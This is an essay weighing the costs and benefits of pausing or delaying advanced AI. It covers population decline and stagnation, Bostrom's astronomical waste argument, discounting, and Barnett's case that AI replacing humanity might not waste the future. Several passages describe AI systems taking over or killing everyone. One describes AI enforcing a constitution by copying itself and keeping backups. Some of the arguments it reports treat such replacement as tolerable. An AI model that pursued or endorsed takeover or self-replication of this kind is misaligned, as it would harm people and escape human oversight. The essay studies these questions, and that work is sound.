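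That may be too high. Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick (2026), in *Terra Incognita*, estimate that world fertility has probably already dropped below the level that keeps a population steady. The IMF's *The Debate over Falling Fertility* (2025) puts that drop at around 2050. The estimates differ partly because of the level itself. The usual figure of 2.1 births per woman suits rich countries, but more children die young in poor ones, so Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick put the world's figure at about 2.2. They expect the population to peak at about 9 billion around 2056, according to Aris (2026), in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*. Recent data support their view, with 37 countries recording 9.3 percent fewer births than the United Nations had projected.

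Few population projections go beyond 2100. *What will society look like after the world's population hits its peak?* (2026), from the Austrian research institute IIASA, includes projections to 2300 by IIASA's Samir KC. In his central scenario, the population falls to about 4.2 billion by 2300, roughly its size in the late 1970s. His scenarios range from 1 billion to more than 15 billion, so the population could either shrink or grow.

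The central scenario assumes that fertility settles at 1.75 births per woman, which looks optimistic. In *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility*, Geruso and Spears (2026) examined how many children women had over their lifetimes and found that where this number had fallen low, it had not recovered. Government incentives often affect the timing of births more than the number. Singapore has committed nearly S$7 billion to marriage and parenthood in its 2026 financial year, yet its fertility rate fell to a record low of 0.87 in 2025. Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick expect a small rebound at most, though they add that AI could change this.

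A recovery could still come from groups that keep having large families. If a group of two million people doubled in every 25-year generation, it would reach 8 billion in 300 years. The group would have to keep its high birth rate as it grew, however, and MacAskill points out that modern secular culture has already lowered birth rates in some religious groups. The demographers Wolfgang Lutz and Guillaume Marois question whether a recovery is needed. They argue, in a commentary described in IIASA's *Is low fertility really an economic threat?*, that low fertility can be sustainable and even good for the economy.

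### Growth with fewer and fewer people

The most careful treatment of what a shrinking population does to progress is by Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?* His main equation is

growth rate of knowledge = α × N^λ / A^β

N is the number of people, A is the stock of ideas, and α is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra people add to research, given that some will duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. Using data from Bloom and colleagues, Jones takes β to be about 3 if λ is 1. With those values, each time knowledge doubles, the next 1 percent of progress takes eight times as many people.

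If the population grows steadily, the top of the fraction can keep pace with the bottom, and growth continues indefinitely. If the population stays constant, progress slows down but never stops, and living standards still rise without limit. Only a shrinking population produces a ceiling. If it shrinks at a rate η each year, income per person eventually levels off at

y*/y₀ = (1 + g / (γη))^(γ/λ)

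where y₀ is income now, g is its present growth rate, and γ is λ divided by β. Suppose income is growing by 1 percent a year and the population is shrinking by 1 percent. With λ at 1 and β at 3, the right-hand side is the cube root of 4, so people end up about 60 percent richer than today. Jones's other set of values gives 90 percent. He calls this outcome the Empty Planet: living standards stop rising while the population slowly disappears.

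The levelling-off is slow. Jones says getting halfway to the ceiling takes 85 to 133 years, which matches his formula if the population shrinks by 0.5 percent a year. If it shrinks by 1 percent a year, the same formula gives about 50 to 75 years.

Jones also finds that a society could reverse a population decline by paying people to have more children, but only if it starts early enough. Part of the value of an extra child is the ideas that he or she will contribute. Once a huge stock of knowledge serves very few people, one more thinker adds little, and even a society that gave children their full value would let its population fall. In Jones's example, it becomes too late when productivity growth drops below about 0.1 percent a year. If productivity is growing by 1 percent a year when the population starts to fall, his equation reaches that point after about 120 to 165 years with a 1 percent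 yearly population decline, or 165 to 235 years with a 0.5 percent decline. In KC's central scenario, the population falls by about 0.4 percent a year after 2100.

In Jones's model, there is limited time to raise birth rates, but no such deadline for building AI. Jones names AI as one thing that could keep growth going with fewer people, and he says his results are not a forecast. People in the model never forget what they have learned, so machines that could do research would restart growth whenever they were built.

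A stall would prevent people from building AI later only if they also lost the ability to build it. Jones mentions the economist Michael Kremer's observation that the people of Tasmania lost technology over thousands of years. Kremer thought such losses probably mattered little for the world as a whole.

### Hanson, MacAskill and Thiel on getting stuck

Robin Hanson, who also proposed the model of grabby aliens, is more pessimistic than Jones. In *Shrinking Economies Don't Innovate*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, he argues that a growing economy rewards inventions with high initial costs, because companies can spread those costs over more and more customers. A shrinking economy would instead favor inventions with low initial costs, so people would patch old systems rather than replace them, and any solutions they hadn't found before the decline "will probably never be found". He doesn't apply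 the point to chips, but the most advanced ones seem especially vulnerable, since they need very expensive factories and a huge market.

Hanson, quoted in Managerial Econ's *Declining fertility rates* (2023), calculates that after a peak of 10 billion people, humanity would die out in 1,660 years if fertility averaged 1.4, or in 830 years if it averaged 1.0. He thinks extinction is unlikely, but he expects innovation to stop quickly once the economy shrinks, and he doubts that people could easily revive a culture of innovation after losing it.

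A reader of Overcoming Bias objected that Hanson's reasoning shows innovation falling to some fraction of its peak, not stopping. Jones's equation supports this objection, because in it growth fades gradually and never reaches zero. Hanson could still be right if a smaller economy discourages invention more than it reduces the number of inventors, an effect Jones's model leaves out. But there is less evidence for Hanson's claim that the decline would be rapid than for his claim that it would happen.

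MacAskill puts the chance of stagnation this century, meaning slower economic growth without a global catastrophe, at 35 percent. He thinks it might last more than a thousand years on average, because there is a small chance that it lasts very long. For example, a 90 percent chance of two centuries and a 10 percent chance of ten thousand years give an average of about 1,200 years.

MacAskill points out that only one country needs to restart progress for the world to recover. Ancient Greece and the medieval Islamic world both stopped advancing for centuries, but people elsewhere later built on their knowledge. He worries that the world is becoming a single culture. If that culture turned against science, or the population kept shrinking, there might be no other society left to restart progress.

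Lifland gives only a 5 percent chance of stagnation this century and estimates that it would last 600 years on average. Much of his difference from MacAskill comes from AI. Lifland sees an 80 percent chance of AI that transforms the economy by 2100, compared with about 33 percent for MacAskill. Even without such AI, Lifland expects some country to try other ways to escape stagnation, including human cloning and genetic enhancement. He also doubts that the world could stay culturally uniform for thousands of years.

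Lifland thinks accelerating AI would be bad. MacAskill says he doesn't know whether it would be good or bad, since it could reduce the risk of stagnation. He is unsure even though he considers a long stagnation fairly likely.

Peter Thiel argued in an essay called "The End of the Future" that technological progress outside the digital world had largely stopped. He stood by that view when Ross Douthat of The New York Times interviewed him in June 2025 (quoted in New Savanna's *Ross Douthat interviews Peter Thiel, who is clueless*, 2025). Thiel considers stagnation a greater danger than AI. According to The Nation (2025), he believes the West began to stagnate in the 1970s and will continue to do so unless something radical happens.

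If Thiel has the date right, though, people developed modern AI during fifty years of stagnation. That counts against the idea that stagnation would stop them from building advanced AI. He could correctly reply that computing was the exception to the general slowdown, but then we can infer little from the slowdown about how long AI research can continue.

### Whether a delay would miss the window

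| Source | When | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Thiel | Since the 1970s | Progress has largely stopped outside computing |
| Bloom and colleagues | Since at least the 1970s | Research productivity falls, with no date for a stall |
| Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick | About 2056 | Population peaks at about 9 billion |
| United Nations | Mid-2080s | Population peaks at 10.3 billion |
| MacAskill | This century | 35 percent chance of stagnation |
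| Lifland | This century | 5 percent chance of stagnation |
| Hanson | Once the world economy shrinks | Innovation soon comes to a halt |
| Jones | 120 to 235 years after the population starts to fall, by his equation | Productivity growth drops to 0.1 percent a year |

The table gives no date for Hanson's stall, but we can roughly estimate one from Jones's equation. The world economy shrinks when the population falls faster than income per person rises. If the population declines by 0.5 percent a year, the economy starts to shrink about 25 to 40 years after the population peaks, between the 2080s and the 2120s. If the decline is 1 percent a year, the economy starts to shrink as soon as the population peaks, which could be as early as 2056.

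Waiting periods of a few months per model, or a pause of two or three years, would end long before any of these dates. A fifty-year treaty would end in 2076, when the United Nations projects that the population will still be growing. On the earlier projection, the population would have been falling for twenty years by then, but a decline of 0.5 percent a year from a peak of 9 billion would leave it about as large as today's. Only someone who accepts the earliest peak, a fast decline and Hanson's view of how quickly innovation stops should expect such a treaty to still be in force when progress stalls.

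Under Jones's slower decline, productivity growth wouldn't fall to 0.1 percent until the 2140s at the earliest. That earliest date assumes we count from today, because the populations of several research-heavy countries are already shrinking. A two-hundred-year ban could well last beyond it.

A rough estimate of the highest plausible loss from delay assumes that a stall is equally likely to begin in any remaining year of this century and would immediately stop work on AI. MacAskill's figures imply about a 52 percent chance of stagnation if transformative AI doesn't arrive, or 0.7 percent a year. If a stall lasted as long as in MacAskill's example, with Ord's yearly risk of 1 in 1,100 from everything except AI, it would have about a 25 percent chance of ending in existential catastrophe. Each year of delay would then reduce the expected future by nearly 0.2 percent, about twice as much as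 Ord's background hazard alone. Lifland's figures, combined with the superforecasters' lower hazard, give a yearly loss of less than 0.02 percent.

The most important assumption here is that a stall could begin next year. The world's population is still growing and AI research is speeding up, so a year's delay would probably do far less harm now than that assumption implies, and more later in the century.

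### AI that already does research

Hanson wrote in *Turn the Ship, or Abandon It* that there was only an "off chance" of human-level AI before innovation paused. Progress in 2026 makes that look much too pessimistic. In November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof, found with Anthropic's AI model Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The analyst djbinder counted in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026) that 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics had been solved in six months, more than from 1992 to 2025. The evaluator METR reported in November that public models usually match or beat the skilled people it tested on coding and optimisation tasks.

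Research productivity has recently risen very fast, at least in mathematics. This doesn't yet overturn Bloom and colleagues' findings, because proofs don't need laboratories, factories or clinical trials, and solving famous problems may do little for the economy. But it weakens the claim that progress depends on the number of people. Researchers could also keep using their current systems during a pause in building stronger ones.

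Existing AI might only postpone the stall. If it made every researcher ten times as productive and then never improved, and the population shrank by 1 percent a year, income per person in Jones's formula would level off at about 3.1 times today's level, instead of 1.6 times without that boost. Companies could raise that ceiling by running more copies of the same models, because a growing number of machine researchers can make up for a falling number of human ones. So a freeze on new models would stop progress only if the existing models were poor substitutes for people in some essential part of research, or if the treaty also limited how many copies companies could run.

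### Whether a pause could become permanent

The more serious worry about a pause is that it might never end. Lonsdale, in *Taking Thiel Seriously on the Antichrist*, quotes Thiel telling Douthat that people's default answer to existential risks is "one-world governance". A government with the power to stop AI everywhere might also be able to make the pause permanent. MacAskill has a related worry that a single global culture could turn against science, especially under a world government.

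*The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* makes a similar case against some philosophers' proposal that humanity spend centuries working out its values before it settles other stars. The essay argues that this could turn into a long halt in growth, partly because hostility to growth might take hold, though it concedes that the proposal doesn't clearly forbid growth. The argument applies better to a pause with no agreed end than to one of a few months, which would leave little time for opinions to harden.

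There is some evidence on both sides. OpenAI resumed work after its eleven-day halt in September 2026, but it had a strong financial incentive to do so. Human cloning is a more worrying precedent. Lifland says taboos prevent it more than technical difficulty does, and those taboos have lasted for decades without a world government to enforce them. He expects countries to abandon them if stagnation threatens, because any country that went ahead could become a world power. The incentive to go ahead would be much stronger with AI.

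This temptation also makes it hard to argue both that rivals would soon cheat on a pause and that the pause would last forever, which are two common objections. A pause is unlikely to last forever if rivals soon cheat, and cheating is less of a problem if governments can enforce the pause for centuries. A critic can consistently say that either might happen, but should then divide the probability between them.

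The risk is easy to add to the test for whether a delay is worth it. If q is the chance that a pause becomes permanent, and never building advanced AI would lose nearly all of the future's value, the pause is worthwhile roughly when

r > c × D + q

A two-year pause that lowers the transition risk by 2 percentage points is therefore a mistake if it has a 3 percent chance of never ending. Nobody has a good estimate of q, the chance that a pause never ends. It is probably very small for a legally required 60-day wait for each new model, and larger for a treaty with no end date. Governments could reduce it by making a treaty expire unless they voted to renew it, though an expiry date would also give a country that wanted to race an easy way out.

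## Moral theory: the astronomical waste argument and its critics

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom calculates that every second of delay loses trillions of potential lives. He still concludes that people who care about those lives should put safety before speed, because extinction would lose nearly all of the future's value, while starting late would lose much less. A pause that never ended would also lose nearly all of that value.

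### Trillions of lives a second

Bostrom estimates how many people could live on the energy that stars now radiate into empty space. He counts only the Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxies that includes our own, and assumes it contains about 10¹³ stars. One of his estimates assumes that future minds run on computers.

1. A civilisation with very advanced nanotechnology might build a planet-sized computer around each star, able to perform 10⁴² operations per second.
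2. With 10¹³ stars, that makes 10⁵⁵ operations per second.
3. Simulating a human brain takes about 10¹⁷ operations per second, and simulating its surroundings adds little.
4. The supercluster could therefore run 10³⁸ human minds at once.
5. If each life lasts a century, every century of delay loses 10³⁸ lives, or about 10²⁹ per second.

The last division actually comes out nearer to 3 × 10²⁸, which Bostrom rounds up.

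His other estimate assumes flesh-and-blood people. If 10¹⁰ of them could live around an average star, the supercluster could hold 10²³, and each second of delay would lose more than ten trillion (10¹³) lives. Ten trillion is about 1,200 times the number of people now alive.

Nobody knows whether a simulated mind would feel anything, or whether ten billion people could live around an average star. Bostrom says the exact numbers don't matter as long as they are huge, and he is right, because his argument works the same way for any large number.

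The astronomer Milan Ćirković had already made an even larger estimate, which Bostrom cites. Walker (2002), in *Practical Cosmology Symposium*, announced their papers as the opening pair of an online discussion. In *Cosmological Forecast and Its Practical Significance* (2002), Ćirković calculated how much information a civilisation could have processed with a century of the supercluster's starlight. He assumed that it could use a tenth of the energy and that one human life takes 10²³ bits. An expanded version, *Forecast for the Next Eon*, gives the result as 5 × 10⁴⁶ lives lost per century of delay. Bostrom preferred his own, much lower figures because no known technology comes close to capturing all that energy.

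Ćirković took his number as a reason to hurry. He imagined a civilisation that expects to live forever in a universe without horizons, so it feels free to spend its time on art and the good life. Then its astronomers discover that the universe's expansion is speeding up, and it no longer has time for leisure. He warned that too much caution about settling space might deprive humanity of "a substantial fraction" of all the experience it could have had, and might have done so already.

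His calculation doesn't support that warning, because he gives a number of lives and never compares it with the total. If humanity loses 2 parts in 10 billion of its reachable resources each year, a century's delay loses 2 parts in 100 million. At that rate, losing a substantial fraction would take hundreds of millions of years.

### Why Bostrom puts safety first

For a utilitarian, who wants as much total welfare as possible, the figures seem to decisively favor speed. Settling the supercluster one second sooner would add at least ten trillion lives, which no ordinary charity can match. Bostrom admits that this looks like an argument for "the greatest possible urgency of technological development".

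He adds that people needn't be utilitarians for the argument to apply to them. Someone might value friendship, noble character or the appreciation of beauty as well as happiness. The loss is still enormous as long as more of these things is better and it doesn't matter when they exist.

But a civilisation that dies out never settles the supercluster. Galaxies last for billions of years, while people can realistically cause delays of only years or decades. Bostrom concludes that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years. He doesn't show the arithmetic, but the figure follows if the resources last at least a billion years, since 1 percent of a billion is 10 million. He therefore advises utilitarians to minimise existential risk. His answer is less clear on the person-affecting view, where people alive now could die waiting, and his 2026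 paper makes a case for speed based on their lives.

The argument favors safety over speed because a year's delay loses only a tiny fraction of the lives that extinction would. On the lower estimate, 10²³ people would be alive at any time. If each lives for a century, 10²¹ people are born and die every year. If the supercluster can support them for 5 billion years, there will be 5 × 10³⁰ lives in all. A year's delay then loses 10²¹ lives, which is over 100 billion times the present population of the world but only 2 parts in 10 billion of the total. Reducing the risk of extinction by one in a billion would save five times as many lives in expectation.

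Using the estimate for computer minds instead multiplies both the yearly loss from delay and the loss from extinction by a million billion. So anyone who cites the lives lost per second as a reason for speed must also accept that a mistake that caused extinction would be worse by the same factor.

### How much safety pays for a delay

On the impersonal view, a delay is worthwhile if r > c × D, where r is the reduction in risk, c is the fraction of value lost per year of delay, and D is the length of the delay in years. The results below set c at 2 parts in 10 billion, the loss from galaxies moving out of reach.

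| Delay | Cut in existential risk that makes it worthwhile |
|---|---|
| 90 days, the longest wait per model that Amodei proposes | More than 5 in 100 billion |
| 126 days, the total delay in Gould and Bostock's model | More than 7 in 100 billion |
| 20 years | More than 4 in a billion |
| 50 years | More than 1 in 100 million |
| 50 million years | More than 1 percentage point |

The last row is five times as generous as Bostrom's 10 million years, which he gave as a minimum.

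These thresholds account only for astronomical waste. If advanced AI would also remove all of Ord's yearly risk of 1 in 1,100 from other causes, a 20-year delay would have to cut the risk from AI by almost 2 percentage points to break even. With the superforecasters' estimate, it would have to cut that risk by about 0.15 percentage points. On both estimates, the risk from other causes during those 20 years, such as a pandemic or a war, matters at least 300,000 times as much as the astronomical waste from the delay.

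The test also doesn't favour delay as such, because slowing down can raise the risk as well as lower it. Bostrom's argument supports whichever course is safest, and the value lost through delay is far too small to change that choice.

### Discounting the future

Bostrom gives a life a billion years from now the same weight as a life today. Economists usually give later benefits less weight, taking off a fixed percentage for each year of delay. At 1 percent a year, a benefit 1,000 years away counts for about 1/21,000 as much as it would now. The Virgo Supercluster is tens of millions of light years across, so filling it would take at least tens of millions of years. At that rate, even 10³⁸ minds living then would count for far less than one person today, which removes the cosmic case for speed.

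Discounting at 1 percent a year also removes most of the case for safety. Postponing everything that AI will bring by one year lowers its discounted value by about 1 percent, so c rises from 2 in 10 billion to 1 in 100. A 20-year delay would then have to reduce the risk by roughly 20 percentage points to be worthwhile. Discounting can therefore give a strong reason to hurry, but that reason depends mostly on what AI might do in the next century or two, because a steady stream of benefits discounted at this rate gets 86 percent of its value from the first 200 years.

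There are good reasons to discount money: people in the future will probably be richer, so an extra pound will matter less to them, and the money may never arrive. Discounting welfare is much harder to justify, and Bostrom points out that utilitarians commonly refuse to do it. Someone in the year 1026 who discounted welfare at 1 percent a year would have treated one death in their own time as worse than 20,000 deaths today.

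Bostrom claims that his conclusion survives "some degree" of discounting, but a fixed annual rate would have to be tiny. At one part in a billion a year, value a billion years away keeps more than a third of its weight, but at one part in 10,000, even value a million years away has practically none. He also concedes in a footnote that utilitarians may have to compromise on discounting if their actions could affect infinitely many people. Adding up welfare can't be used to compare actions when the total is infinite whatever anyone does.

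A better reason to give the future less weight is that it may never arrive. If humanity faced a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction every year forever, surviving this year would secure only about 1,000 more years on average, which is too short to settle other galaxies. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) states the consequence in its subtitle, "Acknowledging Extinction Risk Reduces the Incentive to Prevent It". Bostrom's argument works only if humanity has a reasonable chance of eventually becoming safe for a very long time.

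### Predicting effects over billions of years

Longtermism is the view that improving the very long-run future is a key moral priority. In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Matthew Barnett (2026) objects that nobody can predict what a policy will do that far ahead. He points out that experts can't agree on what a housing policy will do in twenty or thirty years, despite plenty of data. He thinks it absurd to accept great harm now in exchange for calculated benefits over the next billion years. He favours accelerating AI for the sake of people alive today, whose gains from medicine and economic growth he considers much easier to foresee.

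Philosophers call this problem cluelessness. One answer, which Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill develop in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), is to look for states of the world that tend to last once they begin. Extinction is the clearest example. It is easy to predict that an extinct species will still be extinct in the year 3000, but very hard to predict how a housing policy will affect the world by then.

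Some broad predictions may also be possible even when detailed ones are not. Charlie Guthmann, replying to Barnett, imagines someone five million years ago who learns that humans are coming and has to guess what will happen to chimpanzees. That person couldn't foresee zoos or logging, but might well guess that humans would become dominant and that there would be fewer chimpanzees.

Guthmann also objects that Barnett can't claim ignorance about the harms of AI and then take the benefits for granted. The podcaster Rob Wiblin similarly objected in June 2026 to counting long-run benefits but not long-run costs. This objection doesn't quite apply to Barnett, who tries to leave both out, but it does apply to anyone who argues for speed by appealing to a great future in space while calling long-run risks too speculative to consider.

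Even Barnett's short-term forecasts may be less reliable than he thinks. Vasco Grilo, who broadly agrees with him, suggests that predictions fail after a certain amount of change, however long that change takes. If the world economy grew ten times as fast, we might be able to predict only a few years ahead instead of a few decades. Barnett expects AI to cause this kind of growth, so the cures he hopes for would arrive in a world that is already hard to predict.

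The strongest objection to the cosmic case for speed is that the long-run effect of a delay is unpredictable. A one-year delay now would lose humanity a year's worth of galaxies only if humanity were still a year behind when it launched its ships, perhaps thousands of years from now. A war, a century of slow progress or a better engine could easily erase the difference. Ord's work on progress examines when a head start would last.

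### Small chances of enormous value

Nobody can measure whether a policy lowers existential risk by 5 in 100 billion. It seems mad to use such a number to decide what billions of people should give up, but the future is so valuable that we seem to have to. Philosophers call this problem fanaticism. The standard example is the St Petersburg game, in which a player tosses a coin until it lands heads and the prize doubles with every tail. The average winnings are infinite, so someone who cared only about averages would pay any price to play.

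The case for making AI safer doesn't depend on such small probabilities. Even if the risk from AI is 1 percent, as the superforecasters estimate, a delay that removed a hundredth of that risk would lower the chance of extinction by 1 in 10,000. Governments already take precautions against dangers of that size. The tiny numbers in the table are only the smallest reductions in risk that would make a delay worthwhile.

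Another response is to put a ceiling on how good the future can be. Forethought considers this in *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), with the example of a hundred billion happy people who live in peace, free to do almost anything, on a restored Earth and beyond. Most people wouldn't give up a guarantee of that world for a 0.1 percent chance of a better one and a 99.9 percent chance of extinction. If they are right, a few billion extra galaxies add very little. A ceiling would therefore weaken the cosmic case for speed more than the case for safety, because starting slightly late would lose almost no value, while extinction would still lose almost all of it.

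Forethought, however, doesn't think the ceiling works, because it would make the value of our actions depend on how much happiness there had already been in ancient societies or on alien planets. A similar limit on how bad things can get is also hard to believe, because ten times as many beings in agony seems about ten times as bad. If only goodness is limited, and the limit is low, even a tiny chance that somebody fills 10²² star systems with misery makes humanity's survival bad on average, so a theory meant to avoid fanaticism would recommend extinction.

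### More than survival

Bostrom has also expressed the priority of safety as a rule, Maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning one without an existential catastrophe. Forethought shares his concern for the distant future but rejects the rule, because people might also affect how good the future is if humanity survives.

Suppose terrorists with advanced bioweapons have a 1 percent chance of killing everyone this century. A strong world government would remove that danger, but it would also be more authoritarian, permanently making the future 5 percent worse. Maxipok recommends the world government. *Beyond Existential Risk* splits the effect of such a choice into two parts:

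(Pₓ − P₀) × K₀ + Pₓ × (Kₓ − K₀)

P is the chance of avoiding catastrophe, K is the average value of the future if humanity avoids it, x marks the action and 0 marks doing nothing special. With K₀ set to 1, the world government adds 0.01 by improving safety and subtracts 0.05 by making the future worse, so it leaves humanity 4 percent worse off.

Maxipok would still be a good guide if nearly all possible futures were either close to worthless or close to ideal. Some people hope that any decent civilisation will eventually work out what is right and do it. Forethought replies that a future dictator might learn what is right and not care, or might avoid finding out. Different groups might also divide up space, with some using their share well and others badly, so the total value would fall between the two extremes.

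Another defence of Maxipok is that the effects of anything short of extinction eventually fade. Forethought thinks advanced AI could make some of them last. A ruler could tell AI systems to enforce a constitution, and the systems could copy themselves, keep backups and check that their goals hadn't drifted. Star systems may also be easy to defend, so whoever claims one first might keep it indefinitely. Forethought considers a permanent arrangement of this kind at least as likely this century as extinction.

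This gives delay another possible benefit. If it makes a surviving future better by a share g, the test becomes roughly

r + g > c × D

If a 20-year delay gave people time to agree on fair rules and made the future one millionth better, the gain would be 250 times the loss from astronomical waste. Forethought lists international agreements that change the timing of advanced AI as one way to get a better settlement. But a delay can also make the future worse, which means g is negative. If governments could enforce a pause only by creating the world government in the example, the pause would have to lower existential risk by about 5 percentage points to be worthwhile.

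### If AI replaced humanity

Barnett's most important objection is that AI systems that killed everyone would presumably survive, and could build their own civilisation and settle the galaxies in humanity's place. He calls this a "catastrophe of replacement". An asteroid that killed everyone, by contrast, might also end the chance that intelligent life from Earth ever reaches the stars. Replacement by AI would be a disaster for the eight billion people now alive, but in his view not an astronomical one, because the stars wouldn't go to waste.

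If he is right, the huge numbers no longer matter to the argument, and the danger to people now alive has to be weighed against the lives that AI could save. He would accept a one-year delay that cut the risk of extinction by 10 percentage points, but would reject a ten-year delay that cut it by one point, because nearly a billion people might die in the meantime of diseases and ageing that AI could have treated. On Bostrom's impersonal test, a ten-year delay needs to lower the risk by only 2 in a billion, and one percentage point is five million times that.

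Barnett also argues that any AI powerful enough to kill everyone could "just as easily" cure ageing. A commenter, Aaron, replied that curing ageing is a narrow target that somebody has to aim for, while wiping out humanity could be a side effect of almost any sufficiently ambitious goal. This seems right, since an AI could be capable of both without being equally likely to do both.

Barnett's reading of Bostrom's 2003 argument, that it applies only to the end of all intelligent life, is too narrow. The paper's definition of existential risk also includes anything that would permanently and drastically curtail the potential of "Earth-originating intelligent life", such as an AI civilisation that produced nothing of value. But AI systems built on Earth are Earth-originating intelligent life too, so a flourishing civilisation of machines might not count as an existential catastrophe even if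 every human had died. The definition leaves open whether the machines' activities have value.

We can add this to the test. Let k be the value of a future run by AI systems that have replaced humanity, as a share of the value of a future in which humanity survives. Preventing a takeover then saves only the difference, and a delay is worthwhile when

r × (1 − k) > c × D

Suppose a one-year delay lowers the chance of a takeover by one percentage point. Astronomical waste would outweigh that benefit only if k were above 0.99999998. The replacement argument therefore works only if the two futures are almost exactly equal in value, or the AI future is better. David Denkenberger made essentially this point in a comment on Barnett's post, saying such a close match is extremely unlikely.

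Barnett answered that humans may lose control eventually whatever they do now, so preventing a takeover this century might only delay that loss by a very short time on a cosmic scale. Denkenberger also thinks an eventual loss of control is likely, but he pointed out that Barnett's argument requires it to be certain. Even if there were only a 1 percent chance that preventing a takeover now would secure the future for good, and an AI future would be 10 percent worse, one percentage point of safety would still be worth 50,000 years of astronomical waste.

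Denkenberger's reply shows that the stakes remain astronomical, but it doesn't show which future would be better. Someone with no idea might set the average value of k at 1, in which case preventing a takeover would have no impersonal value. So the disagreement depends on whether we have any reason to expect a future controlled by machines to be worse.

One possible reason is that they may not be conscious. Bostrom has described such a world as "a Disneyland without children", full of marvels that nobody enjoys. Barnett thinks this worry is confused because it assumes, without justification, that living tissue has something sophisticated computers must lack. In *A reflection on the posts I have written*, he writes that future AI systems are quite likely to be moral patients, beings whose welfare matters for its own sake. He argues that being made of silicon is not a good enough reason to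 treat them differently from humans.

His view may well be correct, but "quite likely" isn't enough. If there is a 10 percent chance that the machines feel nothing, and they would otherwise do as well as humans, k falls to 0.9. To bring k back to 1, conscious machines would have to do about 11 percent better than humans. That is possible, since people could design them to be happier than humans evolved to be, but it needs a separate argument.

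Dylan Richardson suggests that conscious AI systems might have mental lives that begin and end with each task, or feel mostly pain, or form one enormous mind. As a "random guess", he gives a 50 percent chance that their mental states would be too short-lived for them to build a civilisation. That seems too high for systems that had overthrown humanity, because they would probably have had to plan ahead and remember their plans. His other possibilities are harder to dismiss, and a future full of pain would make k negative.

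The machines' values matter at least as much. Guthmann expects an AI that killed everyone to turn resources into welfare less efficiently than he would like, and he fears it might create terrible suffering. A defender of replacement can answer that AI values could equally turn out better than ours. That may be reasonable for AI in general, but the systems in question chose to kill eight billion people or didn't mind doing so, which is some evidence about how they would treat other beings who got in their way. They might still be kind to one another, as human conquerors sometimes were.

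*AI risks are not fundamentally unique* defends the replacement of humans by machines by comparing humanity to a tribe of hunter-gatherers. Farming destroyed the world as many tribes knew it, often violently, yet we don't think all value ended with them. On this view, people who equate the end of humanity with the end of the world make the same mistake as a tribe that thought all value would end with it. The comparison is a good warning against assuming that only beings like us matter. But the farmers were also human, and we know that humans can love their children and enjoy a summer evening, while we don't know whether the machines would be capable of anything comparable.

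Replacement does strengthen a different argument for speed, which Barnett doesn't make. Until AI systems can maintain themselves, an engineered pandemic that killed everyone would leave no machines to carry on. If an AI takeover would destroy only a tenth of the future's value and a pandemic would destroy all of it, the pandemic is ten times as bad. Cutting the risk of takeover by one percentage point would then save only 0.1 percent of the future's value, barely more than the expected loss from one year of Ord's non-AI hazard. Someone who is optimistic about successor machines and worried about pandemics therefore has an impersonal reason to hurry, though that reason doesn't depend on the astronomical waste argument.

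### Whether delay makes AI safer

All these calculations assume that a delay lowers the risk, which Barnett doubts. He argues that aircraft, lifts and anaesthesia became safe because people used them widely, saw what went wrong and fixed it, and that a pause would interrupt this process for AI. He also points out that AI models have become better at doing what users want, and he sees no evidence that their good behaviour is an act.

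A commenter replied that this is an odd reason to accelerate, since people adapt more easily to gradual change than to rapid change. The failures in Barnett's examples were also limited in scale. Engineers could study a crashed aircraft because the crash had killed only the people on board or nearby. If the first serious failure of an AI system killed everyone, nobody would be left to learn from it. His argument is strong for the many AI failures that will be smaller. His reassurance about current models dates from January 2026, months before the incident that led OpenAI to halt work on its most capable models. That incident suggests that developers still have safety problems to solve before releasing such models to the public, though it doesn't prove deception.

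Toby Tremlett gives a reason for caution that applies even if machines would be worthy successors. People might use AI to make biological weapons before AI systems can keep running without humans. If those weapons killed everyone, the power stations would soon fail and the AI systems would stop. That would be the kind of extinction Bostrom had in mind, because nobody would be left to use the stars.

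Guy Raveh suggests getting the benefits without the danger by speeding up specialised tools such as AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, while slowing down general-purpose language models. Barnett answers that general-purpose systems are both useful and dangerous because they can do almost any job. He adds that more medical research in 1925 wouldn't have produced widespread MRI scanners, which also depended on other industries, such as large-scale liquid helium production. Barnett may be right that specialised tools can't deliver everything he hopes for, but they could still reduce what people lose during a delay.

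Others doubt that AI poses much existential risk. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that if the leading arguments for the danger fail, the case for putting existential risks ahead of poverty, global health and climate change also weakens. A low risk leaves less for a delay to remove, but this doesn't rescue the argument for hurrying to avoid wasted resources. Even if the transition risk were only one in a million, a delay that removed just a hundredth of it would make up for 50 years of lost galaxies.

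## Mathematical models of when to build

The test r > c × D shows whether a particular delay is worthwhile, but not which date would be best. A few models are meant to find the best date. Suppose the transition risk starts at 10 percent and safety work lowers it by 5 percent of its current value each year. A planner who worried only about lost galaxies would then wait about 340 years. A background hazard of 0.1 percent a year shortens the wait to 33 years, and a reckless rival can reduce it to zero.

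### Moving all progress forward by a year

In a 2024 paper for Forethought, Toby Ord asks what humanity would gain if everything, from science to moral norms, were a year ahead of where it would otherwise have been. He again measures the value of the future as the area under a curve.

Suppose humanity has four years left, worth 10, 20, 30 and 40 units. A burst of progress lets it skip the first year's conditions and start with the second's.

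| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No burst of progress | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 100 |
| Progress a year ahead, same end date | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 140 |
| Progress a year ahead, end a year earlier | 20 | 30 | 40 | – | 90 |

Suppose humanity advances progress by one year, and that a present year is worth 10 and a final year 50. If an outside event, such as the Sun burning out, fixes the end date, humanity gives up a year worth 10 and gains one worth 50, a net gain of 40. If progress also brings the end forward by a year, perhaps by leading sooner to a weapon that kills everyone, humanity only loses the year worth 10. In Ord's general version, the gain in the first case is the value of a final year minus the value of a present year, and the loss in the second is the value of a present year.

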